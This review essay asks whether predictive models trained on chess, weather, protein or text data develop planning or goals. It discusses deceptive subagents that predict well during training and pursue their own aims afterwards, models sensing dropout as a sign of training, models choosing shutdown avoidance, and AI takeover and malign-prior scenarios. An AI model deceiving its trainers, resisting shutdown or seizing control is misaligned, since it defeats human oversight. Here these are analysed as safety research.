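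*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, under which a model plans a word only if its representation of that word causes both the word and the earlier text that leads up to it. For example, a model about to write "accountant" must first write "an" instead of "a". Some models meet this standard in simple cases. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large models seldom plan far ahead.

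A model that chooses words leading up to a rhyme isn't steering in the relevant sense either, because human poets write this way and accurate predictions of their next words have to reflect that.

### Orbits from rules of thumb

Planets don't plan their movements, so they are a useful contrast with chess players. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' positions. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

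They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance. They trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best fit its outputs. The formulas were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

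Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for each task. This weakens the argument that training on varied data will produce a short procedure that works everywhere. Newton's law fits on one line and holds in all 10 million systems, but training did not produce it. Similarly, a general search program might be the shortest solution to some prediction problem, but training might produce a different one.

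In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set-up with one planet, gave the network ordinary numbers, and added noise to the inputs during training. What this network learned depended on how many past positions it received.

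| Past positions | Best fit of a probe for the force (R²) | Best fit of a probe for the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When given two past positions, the network computed forces, as Newton did. When given a hundred, it represented the planet's elliptical orbit, as Kepler did, and predicted more accurately. Both are sensible ways to forecast an orbit, and neither requires choosing between plans. The network with the long history may work out the ellipse by an internal fitting process like the one von Oswald and colleagues found, but Liu and colleagues' probes show only that the network represents the ellipse, not how it computes it.

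### Weather, proteins and genomes

Most work on larger scientific predictors uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the predictor's activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features and interpret each one by looking at which inputs activate it.

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied the method to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting network that learned from 40 years of global weather records. They found features for tropical cyclones, for long bands of moist air called atmospheric rivers, and for daily and seasonal cycles. The best cyclone feature scored 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while the best single unit of the network scored 0.01. Strengthening the cyclone feature produced forecasts of stronger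 storms, with physically consistent changes to wind and pressure.

Two other features correlated with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs. MacMillan and Ouellette think the network must infer it, but point out that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice varies with the seasons, so a feature that tracked the time of year in polar regions might show much the same correlation.

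*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) warns that changing a feature may improve a forecast even if the feature does not act as the physical process researchers named it after. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that few researchers have so far applied interpretability methods to weather networks.

Protein networks have received more attention. ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, from the rest of the chain. *InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2, converting 320 internal numbers into 10,240 features. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), thousands of these features correspond to binding sites, structural patterns and functional regions.

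The evidence so far suggests that networks that predict a protein's shape use a shortcut rather than searching through possible shapes. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that protein language models mainly memorise and retrieve patterns of amino acids that evolve together. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so a network can infer contacts from these patterns without a search.

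This finding concerns sequence models. ESMFold adds a "folding trunk", more layers that turn the output of such a model into a three-dimensional structure, and a search could in principle take place in those layers. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) traces how features in successive parts of the trunk connect, and a test for search would need this kind of information.

There is less evidence about models trained on DNA. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) reports that features in one such model, Evo 2, correlate with exons and introns (the coding and non-coding stretches of a gene) and with the sites where regulatory proteins attach.

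### Would these studies have found a planner?

The studies of weather, protein and genome networks looked for recognisable concepts, not planning, and research on chess engines shows how much that choice matters. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) recounts that McGrath and colleagues mapped concepts such as the "bishop pair" in AlphaZero in 2022. They weren't looking for search, and the evidence of look-ahead in Leela, a similar engine, came two years later from tests designed to find it.

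Those tests relied on advantages that are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues had the correct line of play for every puzzle, so they could predict which square would matter and when. They also had a weaker network to filter out easy positions. A weather forecast, for example, has no agreed list of intermediate steps to look for.

Finding nothing is stronger evidence of absence when the method was more likely to detect what it was looking for. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a weather network contains an inner search. If a test that never gives false alarms finds nothing, that chance should fall to 9% if the test would detect a search 90% of the time, but only to 47% if it would detect one 10% of the time. Labelling features is probably much closer to the weaker test. The lack of reported planning in these networks is therefore only slight evidence that they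 don't plan. The stronger reason to doubt that they plan is that planning has no obvious use in their tasks.

Better tests seem feasible. Researchers could apply the method of Sandmann and colleagues to ESMFold and read out the shape that each part of the trunk would predict. If the trunk searched, its earlier parts might hold several complete candidate shapes that later parts eliminate. Gradual refinement of a single shape would be evidence against search.

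None of these experiments tested for steering. Editing a network's activity shows how it computes a prediction, but not whether it would respond to a change in what the prediction causes. Frozen networks like these can't adapt to new consequences, but they could still have a fixed bias towards some outcome. The orbit network is so accurate on orbits like those it learned from that any such bias there must be very small.

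The table groups the results by whether agents pursuing goals produced the data.

| Network | World model | Inner search | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data from agents** | | | |
| Othello, championship games | Yes, with more errors than for random games | Not tested | Not tested |
| Leela Chess Zero | Receives the board directly; represents future moves | Probably, but shallow and sometimes overruled | Not tested |
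| Chess network trained on Stockfish's estimates | Receives the board directly | Not examined; weak play in Chess960 suggests heavy use of familiar patterns | Not tested; the preference for winning is in the surrounding code |
| Language models writing couplets | Not the subject of these tests | Some plan a rhyme ahead, but seldom far | Not tested |
| **Data without agents** | | | |
| Othello, random games | Yes, though perhaps incomplete | Not tested | Not tested |
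| Artificial sequences | Yes, a formula for each sequence | Yes, for the best fit to past data | Not tested; the criterion concerns only the sequence |
| Planetary orbits | Rules of thumb, ellipses or forces, depending on the design | Not tested | Not tested |
| GraphCast (weather) | Partly: cyclones and perhaps sea ice | Not tested | Not tested |
| ESM-2 (proteins) | Partly: binding sites and structural patterns | Not tested directly; evidence of memorised patterns instead | Not tested |
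| Evo 2 (genomes) | Features correlate with parts of genes | Not tested | Not tested |

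## Does leaving out data about the model itself prevent goals from forming?

Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on artificial sequences made up only of lists of numbers, and the networks still developed an inner search. Leaving out self-referential data (text about AI, and traces of the model's own outputs, training and users) therefore doesn't prevent search. It might still prevent goal-directed behaviour that requires a model to know something about itself.

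| Behaviour | What the model has to represent | Could the airport's rain model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner search | Candidate answers and a criterion for comparing them | Yes |
| A fixed slant that happens to favour some outcome | Nothing about itself | Yes, by accident |
| Steering that adapts to obstacles | How its outputs affect the world | Only if its data show what its forecasts cause |
| Deceiving its trainers | How its outputs affect the world and its own weights, and how to tell training from use | Only with far more information than a weather archive contains |

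### Deceiving the trainers

A model could deceive its trainers by predicting well during training so that its weights stay as they are, then pursuing its own goal once people use it. Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and Cohen and Hutter restate it for models that learn to imitate people. In their version, the network contains a subagent that controls its output. The subagent believes that it is part of a program on a machine on Earth, that its outputs during training change the network's weights, and that its outputs after training will affect the world. It therefore has a reason to give accurate answers until training ends, and its loss is as low as an honest model's.

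Cohen and Hutter point out that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, and that Hubinger and colleagues argued only that such deception might happen. They give two reasons to doubt that it would happen in a predictor.

The subagent has no grounds for believing in a future beyond the next update, or for any view about which part of the world "it" is. It doesn't need these beliefs either. Like the subagent that directs attention, it would do just as well with a model of the world that ends when the prediction is complete. Existing planning programs compare the consequences of actions well without any view about which part of the world they are.

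The other reason is that training would gradually remove the subagent. Some part of the network must compute the accurate answer. If that part of a rain model computes a 70% chance of rain, the subagent only approves that figure during training, and a constant "yes" would work equally well. Training should therefore repurpose the subagent's weights for something that improves predictions, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent can't steer these updates to protect itself, because the loss stays low only if it approves the accurate answer.

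This second reply is less secure. Suppose the network mixes the accurate forecast with the subagent's alternative, and the share of the accurate forecast is g = 1/(1 + e^−z). The gradient on z is proportional to g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at z = 0 but only 0.000045 at z = 10, so training would hardly correct a subagent that approves the accurate forecast firmly enough. Many training set-ups also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step. At 0.01% a step, a weight that the loss doesn't maintain falls to 37% of its size after 10,000 steps. But not every set-up uses weight decay, and if the subagent shares its weights with useful parts of the network, the loss may maintain them anyway. Cohen and Hutter put less trust in this reply because it depends on the network's design.

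The point about beliefs is enough for the rain model, because its archive doesn't describe weights, updates or computers, but it isn't enough for a language model that was trained on text about all three.

### An oracle with no concept of "me"

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed making an AI's ignorance of itself a design requirement. The oracle would learn to predict hidden parts of a huge dataset, perhaps the whole internet, and would build a model of the world that identifies nothing as the oracle. It might learn from the news that an AI project was running on a certain supercomputer in Mexico, but it would not conclude that it was that project, even if it was. To find a cure for cancer, users would ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years, then copy what the people in the scenario did.

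Byrnes argued that a system can deliberately pursue real-world effects only if it knows both what it is doing (such as writing a 0 into a register) and what follows from that (the programmers see the 0 and change their plans). Consequences are hard to hide from a system that reads the news, so Byrnes wanted to keep the system from knowing what it is doing, by designing the software so that information about the system's own workings never enters its world model.

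Several commenters doubted that anyone could build such a system. One argued that a strong predictor would tend to learn that it affects the world, because knowing this often helps with prediction, and that nobody could tell in advance whether a particular system had learned it. Byrnes withdrew two of the original examples, including the claim that any deterministic program is unaware of itself. The objection is good for an oracle that predicts the internet, where its own answers may end up, but it has little force for the rain model, because the model does not affect the rain.

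Another commenter had worked for a company that sold insights about advertising. The company removed personal details from its customer data and met the European legal standard, but later found that it could still narrow each record down to three people on average. Narrowing 300 million people down to three takes only about 27 bits, or yes-or-no answers, and a few harmless-looking details can supply those. One day's inputs to the rain model can hold up to 266 bits, which leaves plenty of room for traces of the model. But someone who identifies a customer already knows that customers exist and what distinguishes them, whereas a rain model has no such information to match the traces against.

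A third objection was that selection can produce self-preserving behaviour in things that know nothing about themselves, as evolution does in bacteria. Suppose that 10 of 100 forecasting models happen to exaggerate storms, which makes owners feel they need those models. If owners keep 90% of the exaggerating models and 60% of the others each year, the exaggerating models grow from 10% to 46% of the total in five years, even if none of them has a concept of itself. However, this selection happens after training, and if the models are frozen, they will go on exaggerating even when their owners come to dislike it.

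Byrnes replied by distinguishing trial and error, which repeats whatever has worked, from foresight, which picks out effective actions before anyone has tried them. A chess program has foresight, but only about the board. In Byrnes's view, disasters such as a program seizing the power grid require foresight about the physical world, including how the program's calculations affect it. The commenter answered with the example of a program whose only goal is to have zeros in memory. It happens upon a security flaw, then the network, and eventually causes a catastrophe without understanding any of it. The commenter admitted that this would take a great deal of luck. The program would also have to keep learning from the results of its actions, which a model trained on a fixed archive doesn't do.

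One commenter defined an agent as something that tries out different actions in its model of the world and chooses among them by their predicted results. By this definition, storing the sentence "I am running on this computer" isn't enough to make a system an agent, and a system without that sentence is still an agent if it chooses its text by the predicted effects. Removing information about the system from its world model therefore matters less than removing the step that compares the effects of different outputs.

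Byrnes replaced the proposal in a follow-up in August 2019. Hiding a system's own workings from it might make it a worse predictor, since knowing how it came to believe something can be useful. Byrnes also thought by then that the restriction was unnecessary, because gradient descent does not push a model towards making future items easier to predict. Soon afterwards, the worry about manipulative predictions made Byrnes less confident of this, and Byrnes later lost enthusiasm for the whole approach.

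### Training only on science

Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a proposal called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Engineers would train a model only on abstract problems in those fields and inspect its internals to make sure that it represents nothing else. The main attraction is that a model that has little information about people would be much worse at deceiving them.

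Hubinger doesn't think the choice of data is enough, because the most capable models of this kind would probably still have goals that conflict with people's if nothing prevented it. A model limited to its scientific problems might also design a less limited one. Hubinger therefore suggests either preventing inner search altogether or ensuring that any search is short-sighted. Another drawback is that such a model could speed up technology, including AI, without being able to help with AI safety research.

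STEM AI leaves out data about people but can still include data about the model. Engineering and computer science cover chip design, operating systems and the theory of neural networks, so a model trained on all of science could learn in detail how systems like it work. Training only on a protein database or a weather archive is much more restrictive.

### Inferring what the data leave out

A model could learn how AI systems work without learning that it is one. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) illustrates the difference with an actor who has lost his memory. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a medicine every day, but he won't take it until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

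Berglund and colleagues speculate about how a language model might close this gap from its training text alone. If engineers delete every document that shares 2,000 consecutive tokens with another, a document that has matched an earlier one for 1,999 tokens must differ at the next. A model that has read how engineers built its dataset could work this out. Its text also comes mostly from American websites of the 2020s, which would be a strange sample of human language for anyone but a language model to read. The model may also find text by similar models unusually easy to predict. But a model could learn many of these patterns from examples alone, without drawing any conclusion about itself, and Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that this may always happen first.

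Their experiments tested one ingredient, the ability to use facts from training that the prompt doesn't mention. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots, such as "Pangolin answers in German", and then asked how each chatbot would reply to a question. With 300 copies of the same description, the model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% for a model without this training, a difference they attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases, it scored 17%. When the model had to combine facts from two documents, for example that a company makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German, the best score was 9%. Larger models did better.

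In a further experiment, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to write film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to one point, and any answer in German earned ten more. A model already trained on text about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, while a model without that training never learned to answer in German. Text about how a system should behave can therefore lead a model to a high-scoring strategy that it would not find by trial and error.

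Later models can also infer facts that no document states. For instance, the distances from an unnamed city to Madrid, Berlin and Rome are enough to identify the city. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested inferences from scattered evidence in five tasks. The models could state the hidden fact and use it in new tasks without writing out any reasoning, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. It also describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe behaviour they had learned in training, which is closer to self-knowledge.

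These results are strong evidence that deleting explicit statements of a fact doesn't prevent a capable language model from learning it. But each of these models had already learned the concepts it needed, such as cities, companies and chatbots, from a vast amount of text. Somebody who had never heard of cities could not name one from a table of distances, even if they could predict the missing entries well.

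### Noise that marks training

Some evidence that training is under way comes from the training process rather than the data. Dropout, for example, sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off afterwards, so a network that could detect dropout would have a sign of whether it was in training, whatever its data contained.

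In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero tested whether eight language models, with 8 to 36 billion weights, could detect disturbances to their own internal activity. They gave each model two sentences, applied dropout or random noise to its activity on one of them, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. In tests with only one sentence, no model reported a disturbance in more than 12.6% of the cases where there was none. At the highest strengths, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time.

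Disturbed models still answered simple questions about the sentences correctly, so they weren't just picking whichever sentence had been disturbed. Olmo, the one model whose training stages are public, could already identify the disturbed sentence at a rate above chance after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model only learns to predict text. Models found it harder to name the type of disturbance. Only two, both from the Qwen family, became better at naming both types as the disturbance got stronger. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", one of them identified noise up to 86.7% of the time.

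According to their developers' documents, none of these models had been trained with dropout or noise. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether training with dropout would strengthen the ability. They also note that simple probes should easily distinguish dropout from noise. The surprising result is that the models could connect the difference to words.

A weather network has no words to connect with dropout, but its calculations could still come out differently when dropout is off. If dropout is on throughout training, the training loss never measures what the network does without it, so training would not penalise a bias that appears only when dropout is off. Such a bias would be easy to catch, though, because engineers ordinarily test a forecaster on held-out years with dropout off, and the bias would show up as errors. They can also train without dropout, as the developers of many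 recent language models do.

### Removing text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment on leaving data out. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they removed documents that discussed AI or described hostile non-human minds. This filter flagged 9.3% of the main dataset. Two other models got the full dataset plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

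The test put each model in the role of an AI assistant and offered it two actions. One of them, such as avoiding shutdown, was harmful but useful for many goals. Only one of the two sets of questions covered situations that also appeared in the invented documents. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Situations in the invented documents | Other situations |
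|---|---|---|
| Everything | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced harmful choices considerably, but adding examples of AI behaving well reduced them much more. The filtered model had seen few descriptions of how an AI should behave, so its behaviour in that role had to come from the rest of its training data. Choosing at random would produce harmful choices 50% of the time, so the 45% rate for the model trained on the full dataset is weak evidence of a preference for harm. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind because each run was expensive, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

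The differences partly survived further training to make the models helpful and safe. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on everything still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the one with good examples chose it 9% of the time. However, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on everything, so less text about bad AI does not always give a better model.

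These percentages describe what a model predicts a character called an AI assistant would do. They don't show that the model has a goal, and a network that takes in pressure and humidity can't be prompted to play a character. In both kinds of model, though, filters leave gaps, and the model's behaviour in those gaps depends on the rest of its data.

### Traces in weather and protein data

Scientific datasets contain traces of predictive models. Weather archives usually combine measurements with a short forecast, which fills the gaps between stations. If the forecast for some place is 20°C, the thermometer reads 22°C and the weather service gives them equal weight, the archive records 21°C. Once a neural network supplies that forecast, patterns in its predictions enter the archive, and later networks train on them. DeepMind has already gone further with protein data, training AlphaFold 2,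 its network for predicting protein shapes, partly on shapes that an earlier version of the network had predicted.

A successor can lower its loss by learning such habits, for example that recorded temperatures in one valley run a degree too low. It can do this without representing a forecaster, just as it can allow for a faulty thermometer. To steer outcomes, it would also have to represent that something produces these errors, that it is the same kind of thing, and that its own outputs will have effects worth choosing between. None of these steps improves a forecast of an archive that already exists. The experiments on language models show that capable networks can take some of these steps, but the networks tested had all been trained on text about AI, companies and computers.

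A model that learns from both weather records and text is different because it is no longer narrow. It could use everything it has read about neural networks to interpret the traces in its measurements. Developers increasingly combine scientific data with language in this way so that people can ask questions in words.

For a model that stays narrow, a more practical concern is that live data often differ from the archive. Live measurements may be less precise, or some stations may be missing. A forecasting model can respond to these differences without detecting that it is in use, and engineers can learn little about its response from the training loss. They can test it by putting data from past days that the model has not trained on into the live format, then comparing its forecasts with the weather that followed. This would reveal a bias that appears only in live use, whether it came from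 a goal or an ordinary fault.

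## Does learning to predict agents turn a model into one?

Many narrow datasets, unlike a weather archive, record people pursuing goals. Chess players try to win, traders try to make money, and drivers try to arrive without crashing. A model has to capture much of this behaviour to predict it well, so it might seem likely to pick up the goals too.

The pseudonymous writer janus argued in 2022 that a predictor should be distinguished from the agents it predicts, in an essay that Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* explains in plainer language. In janus's view, a predictor is like the laws of physics, and the agents are like people who live under those laws. The laws of physics govern a student who fails an exam, but the failure is the student's. Similarly, if a language model writes a story about a villain with a plan, the plan belongs to the villain, and the model will write the villain's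 downfall just as readily. janus calls the model a simulator and holds that it can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of its own abilities.

A chess predictor fits this description well. It forecasts White's attack and Black's defence, and needs no preference between them. But the distinction describes what the loss rewards, and a trained network could depart from it in ways that don't affect the loss.

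### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training on human behaviour doesn't limit a model to human capability, because predicting someone's output can take more intelligence than producing it. For example, anyone can multiply the primes 101 and 103 and write "10,403, 101, 103". A model given only the first number has to factor it to predict the other two, and with large enough primes no known method could do that in a reasonable time. Similarly, an actor who can predict exactly which errors a person will make, and then acts them out, need not be prone to those errors.

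In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs probably don't think the way people do. One commenter answered that the human brain also predicts its sensory input, a task with no upper limit either. Yudkowsky replied that he only meant to rebut the claim that imitating human text can't produce abilities beyond those of its writers. Others pointed out that what would lower the loss is weak evidence of what a real network will learn.

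The objection is about what a model is able to do, so it leaves janus's distinction between predictor and agent mostly intact. A model that could factor huge numbers to predict a list would still only be predicting the list. But the objection does give us less reason to be reassured by the limited abilities of the people in the data.

### Playing the predicted moves

A chess predictor becomes a chess player as soon as somebody writes a program that plays the moves it forecasts. The program has to turn a set of probabilities into one move, and it usually does so with a setting called temperature, τ. If p(m) is the forecast probability of move m, the program plays m with probability

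p(m)^(1/τ) / Σ_n p(n)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the program draws moves at the predicted frequencies. At lower temperatures, it plays the most likely move more often. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% split equally among six mistakes. The program plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5, and almost always at 0.1.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million weights on Lichess games, using only players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game, but no ratings, rules or picture of the board. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

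They also proved that this can't happen at a temperature of 1 in a simplified setting, where k players contribute equally to the data and the model learns it perfectly. The model then plays like a player picked at random for each move, so its expected score R is the average of theirs:

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ the best player's score

A low temperature amounts to a majority vote, which removes most of the weak players' mistakes if they make different ones. In games played by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

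The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't outplay them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because those players' moves were less varied, and measurements of common positions supported this. They add that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond those of human experts. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this removal of errors skill denoising and distinguishes it from skill selection and skill generalisation.

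The stronger play comes from the vote, which extracts what the players' attempts to win had in common. It doesn't come from a goal that appeared inside the network, because the network's weights are the same at every temperature. If the players had all been trying to lose, the same program would have become good at losing. The network and program together behave in a goal-directed way, because they reliably beat weaker opponents who resist in different ways. But like the tic-tac-toe lookup table, they wouldn't adapt if the rules were reversed.

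Carrying out the likeliest prediction would also turn a model of traders' orders into a trader, if somebody connected it to a brokerage account, and a model of steering angles into a driver. This doesn't work for a rain model, because its likeliest prediction, such as "no rain", is a forecast rather than an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) similarly points out that weather emulators can model how the world changes without containing a planner.

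### Asking for a win

Engineers can also get purposeful behaviour by asking for it. Suppose each game record begins with its result. Ordinary training then teaches the model to predict moves given who won, and by Bayes' rule

P(move | win) = P(move) × P(win | move) / P(win)

If White plays a sharp attack in 20% of games and wins 75% of those, and otherwise plays quietly and wins 50%, a model trained on the records should raise the attack's probability from 20% to 27% when a record begins with "White won". Anyone who always enters "White won" and plays moves sampled from the model's predictions has a program that favours winning moves, although the model has only learned to describe old games accurately.

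Conditioning on success can select only from behaviour in the training data. The Decision Transformer, a type of predictor made for this purpose, takes the desired reward as an input. When researchers trained one on random movements of simulated robots, it reached 4% of the performance it achieved with expert data. Conditioning on success also selects for luck. Suppose that 5 of 100 reckless traders double their money in a week, and none of 900 careful ones do. A model asked for the trades of somebody who doubled their money will trade recklessly, and 95% of the time it will fail to double its money.

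An extreme request can change whose behaviour a model predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a language model asked for a complete solution to AI alignment written a year from now. The model may assign the highest probability to a deceptive AI as the author, and write what that AI would write. A model trained on chess archives could have the same problem, because some players secretly use engines. If one player in 1,000 cheats, and a nearly perfect game occurs half the time with an engine but once in 10,000 games without one, a request for a nearly perfect game is 83% likely to return a cheat's moves.

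porby, who argued that dense feedback leaves a predictor little reason to take intermediate steps, concedes that this property can disappear in use. Prompts or further training that narrow a predictor's outputs can produce behaviour with long-term goals, and porby expects this to become more apparent as models get stronger. The claim about unconditioned predictors survives, but it is a narrow one. porby still considers such a predictor a good foundation, because the people who condition it choose what to ask for.

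### Models tuned to act predict less well

Training a language model to act can make it worse at prediction, which suggests that the two may not draw on the same skills. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares two language models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. The tuned versions were worse at predicting text in all nine collections tested, including records of conversations with chat assistants. Further training on each collection didn't close the gap.

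The tuned models had become very good at predicting their own text. They gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well under 70% for the original models. When Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in 60% of the answers on average. These repeated phrases, called anchor spans, appeared in much the same order each time, like the headings of an outline.

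They suggest that the conflict may be fundamental for a model of fixed size. To carry out a long plan, an agent has to know roughly what it will do later, whereas a predictor has to preserve the real uncertainty about what comes next. If a passage could continue in ten equally likely ways, a predictor that gives each one 10% has an average loss of 2.30 nats. A model that gives one of them 90% and splits the rest evenly has an average loss of 4.06. Lowering a chess model's temperature similarly makes it a better player but a much worse predictor of human moves.

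This is indirect evidence against the idea that prediction training gradually turns models into agents, because the loss penalises the commitment that acting seems to require. Li and colleagues studied general language models and tested only one method of tuning, and some of the damage may be ordinary forgetting. Their experiment also doesn't rule out that a model could contain an agent that stays uncommitted in its forecasts.

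### Staying in character

A predictor that reads its own output might settle into a role. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct an argument for this from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen, who considered it plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In this argument, a model that imitates human text comes to treat its recent outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then outputs the continuation it predicts, in which the AI takes over the world.

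Cohen and Hutter reply that people wrote the training text, so "a person on Earth wrote this" will normally explain it better than "a superintelligence in a story did this". The exception is a prompt written to start such a story. Even then, the model is predicting a human author, who can write that the AI seized power but doesn't know how to seize it.

The second reply is convincing for models that stay close to human ability, but it relies on the limits of human authors. The chess experiments show that a model can outperform the people it learned from, at least by removing their errors. A character could also do harm without taking over the world. Tice and colleagues changed how their language models behaved as assistants by removing text about AI from the training data, so the roles in a model's data matter.

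Narrow models can also start to imitate a particular kind of player. Zhang and colleagues report that their chess model's internal activity reflected the identities of the players, which helps with prediction because weak players are more likely to make weak moves. Now suppose the model is playing, and it initially assigns equal probability to its side being a strong or a weak player. If strong players blunder on 2% of moves and weak ones on 10%, two blunders of its own make a weak player 25 times as likely as a strong one. An accurate predictor should then predict more blunders, so the blundering reinforces itself, even though the model has no aim beyond those of the players it predicts.

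### Agents inside a hypothesis

Paul Christiano's 2016 argument is stranger, because the agents in it don't appear in the data at all. It concerns an ideal predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior. This predictor considers every possible computer program and gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of program), summed over all programs that print x

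To predict what follows 0101, Solomonoff induction compares the total weight of programs that print 01010 with that of programs that print 01011. A 100-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit one. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a short program that runs for trillions of years keeps its full weight.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a write-up by Mark Xu, and Christiano's own retelling in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* develop the argument roughly as follows:

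1. Some short programs simulate whole universes. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify one that eventually contains intelligent beings with goals.
2. The beings discover that their physics is a very short program, and realise that somebody elsewhere may be using the universal prior, which includes their universe.
3. They work out which parts of their universe a simple program would read as its output, and take control of them.
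4. They write out a sequence of data that such a person might be observing. If it matches, their universe becomes one of the programs that have predicted everything correctly so far.
5. At an important moment they write something false that serves their own goals, and the predictor repeats it.

Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats need not be longer than one that stays honest, because the beings themselves decide to cheat, which takes no extra code. The beings can also gain weight in the prior by concentrating on important decisions by people whose version of the prior favours these beings, whereas an honest program has to single out one stream of data from everything in its universe. Xu roughly estimates this advantage at a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits.

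Cohen and Hutter think there would always be a simpler hypothesis than one in which beings simulate the world and choose to broadcast it. If it helps to assume that the data come from an important world that somebody could exploit, a program can pick such a world directly, and adding the beings only makes the program longer. The beings would also have to specify where in that world the data come from, so including them doesn't shorten that part of the program. And if the hypothesis with the beings really were the simplest, people should believe that demons are feeding them their own experiences.

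The crux is whether it takes fewer bits to define an "important decision" directly or to specify a universe whose inhabitants will work it out for themselves, and nobody has counted. Cohen added in the discussion with Christiano that the beings can't observe how their universe produces its output. One simple design has 80 output instructions with three options each, so guessing them all would take about 127 bits, however intelligent the beings are. Christiano replied that they could control many possible outputs at once, and that a program can find a signal built to stand out more easily than a particular camera on Earth.

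#### Would it apply to a real network?

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no computer can calculate the universal prior, so any real system would have to approximate it. This doesn't refute the argument. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* notes that a version of the prior limited to programs of a certain length and running time keeps many of the same properties, and *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* argues that the argument doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior.

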